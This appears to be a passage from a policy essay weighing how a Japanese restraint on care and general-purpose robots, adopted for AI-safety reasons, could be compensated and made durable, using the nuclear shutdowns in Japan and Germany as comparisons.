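The Japanese cost is the government's estimate, and high fuel prices and a weaker yen raised it. It is somewhat more than the ¥3 trillion a year that, in the middle case, Japan would lose without general-purpose robots, so an aging country can evidently bear a loss of this size for years.

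Japanese households' electricity prices rose by about a quarter between fiscal 2010 and 2014, partly because of the nuclear shutdown. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compared regions where prices rose by different amounts, and estimated that higher prices led people to use less heating in cold weather, causing about 1,280 additional deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) attribute most of the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out to deaths from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the nuclear power. People harmed by cold homes or dirty air rarely know that energy policy contributed, and neither group became a political force. The same could be true of people who went without care because robots were restrained.

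Japan's nuclear shutdown lasted because restarting a reactor required several bodies to agree, not because voters kept demanding it. A party that favored nuclear power won the December 2012 election and has led every government since. Restarts were still slow because reactors had to meet new safety standards, utilities sought the consent of local governments, and courts sometimes ordered plants to close again. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the country's largest plant, the regulator approved two reactors in 2017, but the first did not restart until January 2026.

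Germany's nuclear exit had a stronger base in a protest movement that began in the 1970s and had its own party, the Greens. The 2022 energy crisis delayed the exit by only three and a half months, even though most Germans had turned against it by the end. Once the owners had begun dismantling the plants, the country could no longer restart them quickly if it changed its mind. The government had also agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation.

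Restraint on robots would lack two of these supports. Japan closed its reactors after an accident that everyone had seen on television, but restraint would have to begin before robots caused any comparable disaster. Also, nobody could dismantle the technology. Companies in other countries would keep improving their robots and software, so a government that gave in could import better machines within months. In that respect, restraint would be even easier to reverse than Japan's shutdown.

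### What compensation could buy

In the middle case, a five-year delay costs Japan an average of ¥1 trillion a year between 2030 and 2045. For about ¥0.63 trillion a year, the government could raise carers' pay to the level paid by small firms. This is the most useful form of compensation because it could give residents the care that robots would otherwise have provided, though partly at the expense of other industries.

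Paying relatives in cash is simpler. Germany's care insurance lets people take a cash benefit instead of professional home care and pass it on to their families. In 2025 the benefit was between €347 and €990 a month, depending on the level of need. Japan's insurance pays almost entirely for services. Giving ¥50,000 a month to each of Japan's 3.65 million working carers would cost ¥2.2 trillion a year, twice the average loss the payments were meant to offset. Giving the same amount only to the 106,000 who quit their jobs in a year would cost ¥64 billion, but would also reward people for leaving jobs that Japan needs filled.

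In fairness, the rest of the world should contribute, since it would get most of the safety benefit. Japan's ¥1 trillion a year is about $6.4 billion, or 80 cents from every person elsewhere. No institution exists to collect the money, and Korea, Germany and China would also have claims to compensation.

Exemptions cost the government no money. Letting care homes keep their robots would satisfy the opponents who attract the most sympathy and, by the count above, recover 7 percent of the loss, with little effect on AI's dependence on people. Farmers would ask for the same treatment, and so would builders and small factories, whose robots would reduce that dependence more. A government could limit the exemptions by naming the exempt workplaces in the original law and requiring a vote in parliament to add others. Letting officials grant exemptions case by case would favor applicants with the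 best lawyers.

An expiry date makes restraint easier to accept because it limits the loss and lets investors know how long they have to wait. The American data-center bill would instead keep its moratorium until Congress had passed certain protections. The equivalent for robots would be a restraint that lasted until AI developers met a safety standard. This would link the sacrifice to its purpose, but if no one knew how to meet the standard, the restraint would become permanent.

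Restraint is more likely to last if it stays in force when politicians do nothing. Supporters have to win every vote if it lapses unless parliament renews it, but if it continues until a regulator is satisfied, opponents have to win one vote and then perhaps persuade local governments and courts as well. Japan's reactors stayed closed under rules of this second kind. Such rules would also keep a restraint in place after it had stopped doing any good, so a fair version would require the government to publish, every few years, how much care had gone undone and what safety researchers had achieved with the extra time.

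### When restraint would last

Restraint would be most likely to last if governments adopted it before robots became useful in care homes, because people seldom campaign for a machine they have never used. Once residents depended on robots, taking them away would be as visible as closing a nursing home.

Restraint would also need to cover the main producers and users together. If Korea allowed care robots and Japan did not, Japanese families would know what they were missing, and manufacturers would threaten to move. The American data-center bill tries to deal with differences between countries' rules by banning exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections. Japan has less leverage of this kind over robots, since it may have to buy many of them from China.

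The third requirement is enough carers. A country that raised their pay and admitted more migrants could keep restraining robots for years, as Japan went years without most of its nuclear reactors. A country that capped immigration, held down care fees and restrained robots would probably have to abandon one of the three policies. The restraint on robots would probably be the easiest to drop, because dropping it would not require admitting more migrants or raising premiums. Euro.cz cites Marc Einstein, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, who already sees Takaichi's immigration policy as a reason for Japan to use more robots.

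A serious accident caused by AI could strengthen support for restraint by making the danger visible. After Fukushima, Germany's government reversed its nuclear policy within months, though it had decided the year before to keep the reactors running longer. Without such an event, a general restraint on robots in Japan would probably not survive the first years in which they could reliably lift and wash people. A rule limited to data centers and chip plants might survive, because few voters would notice it.
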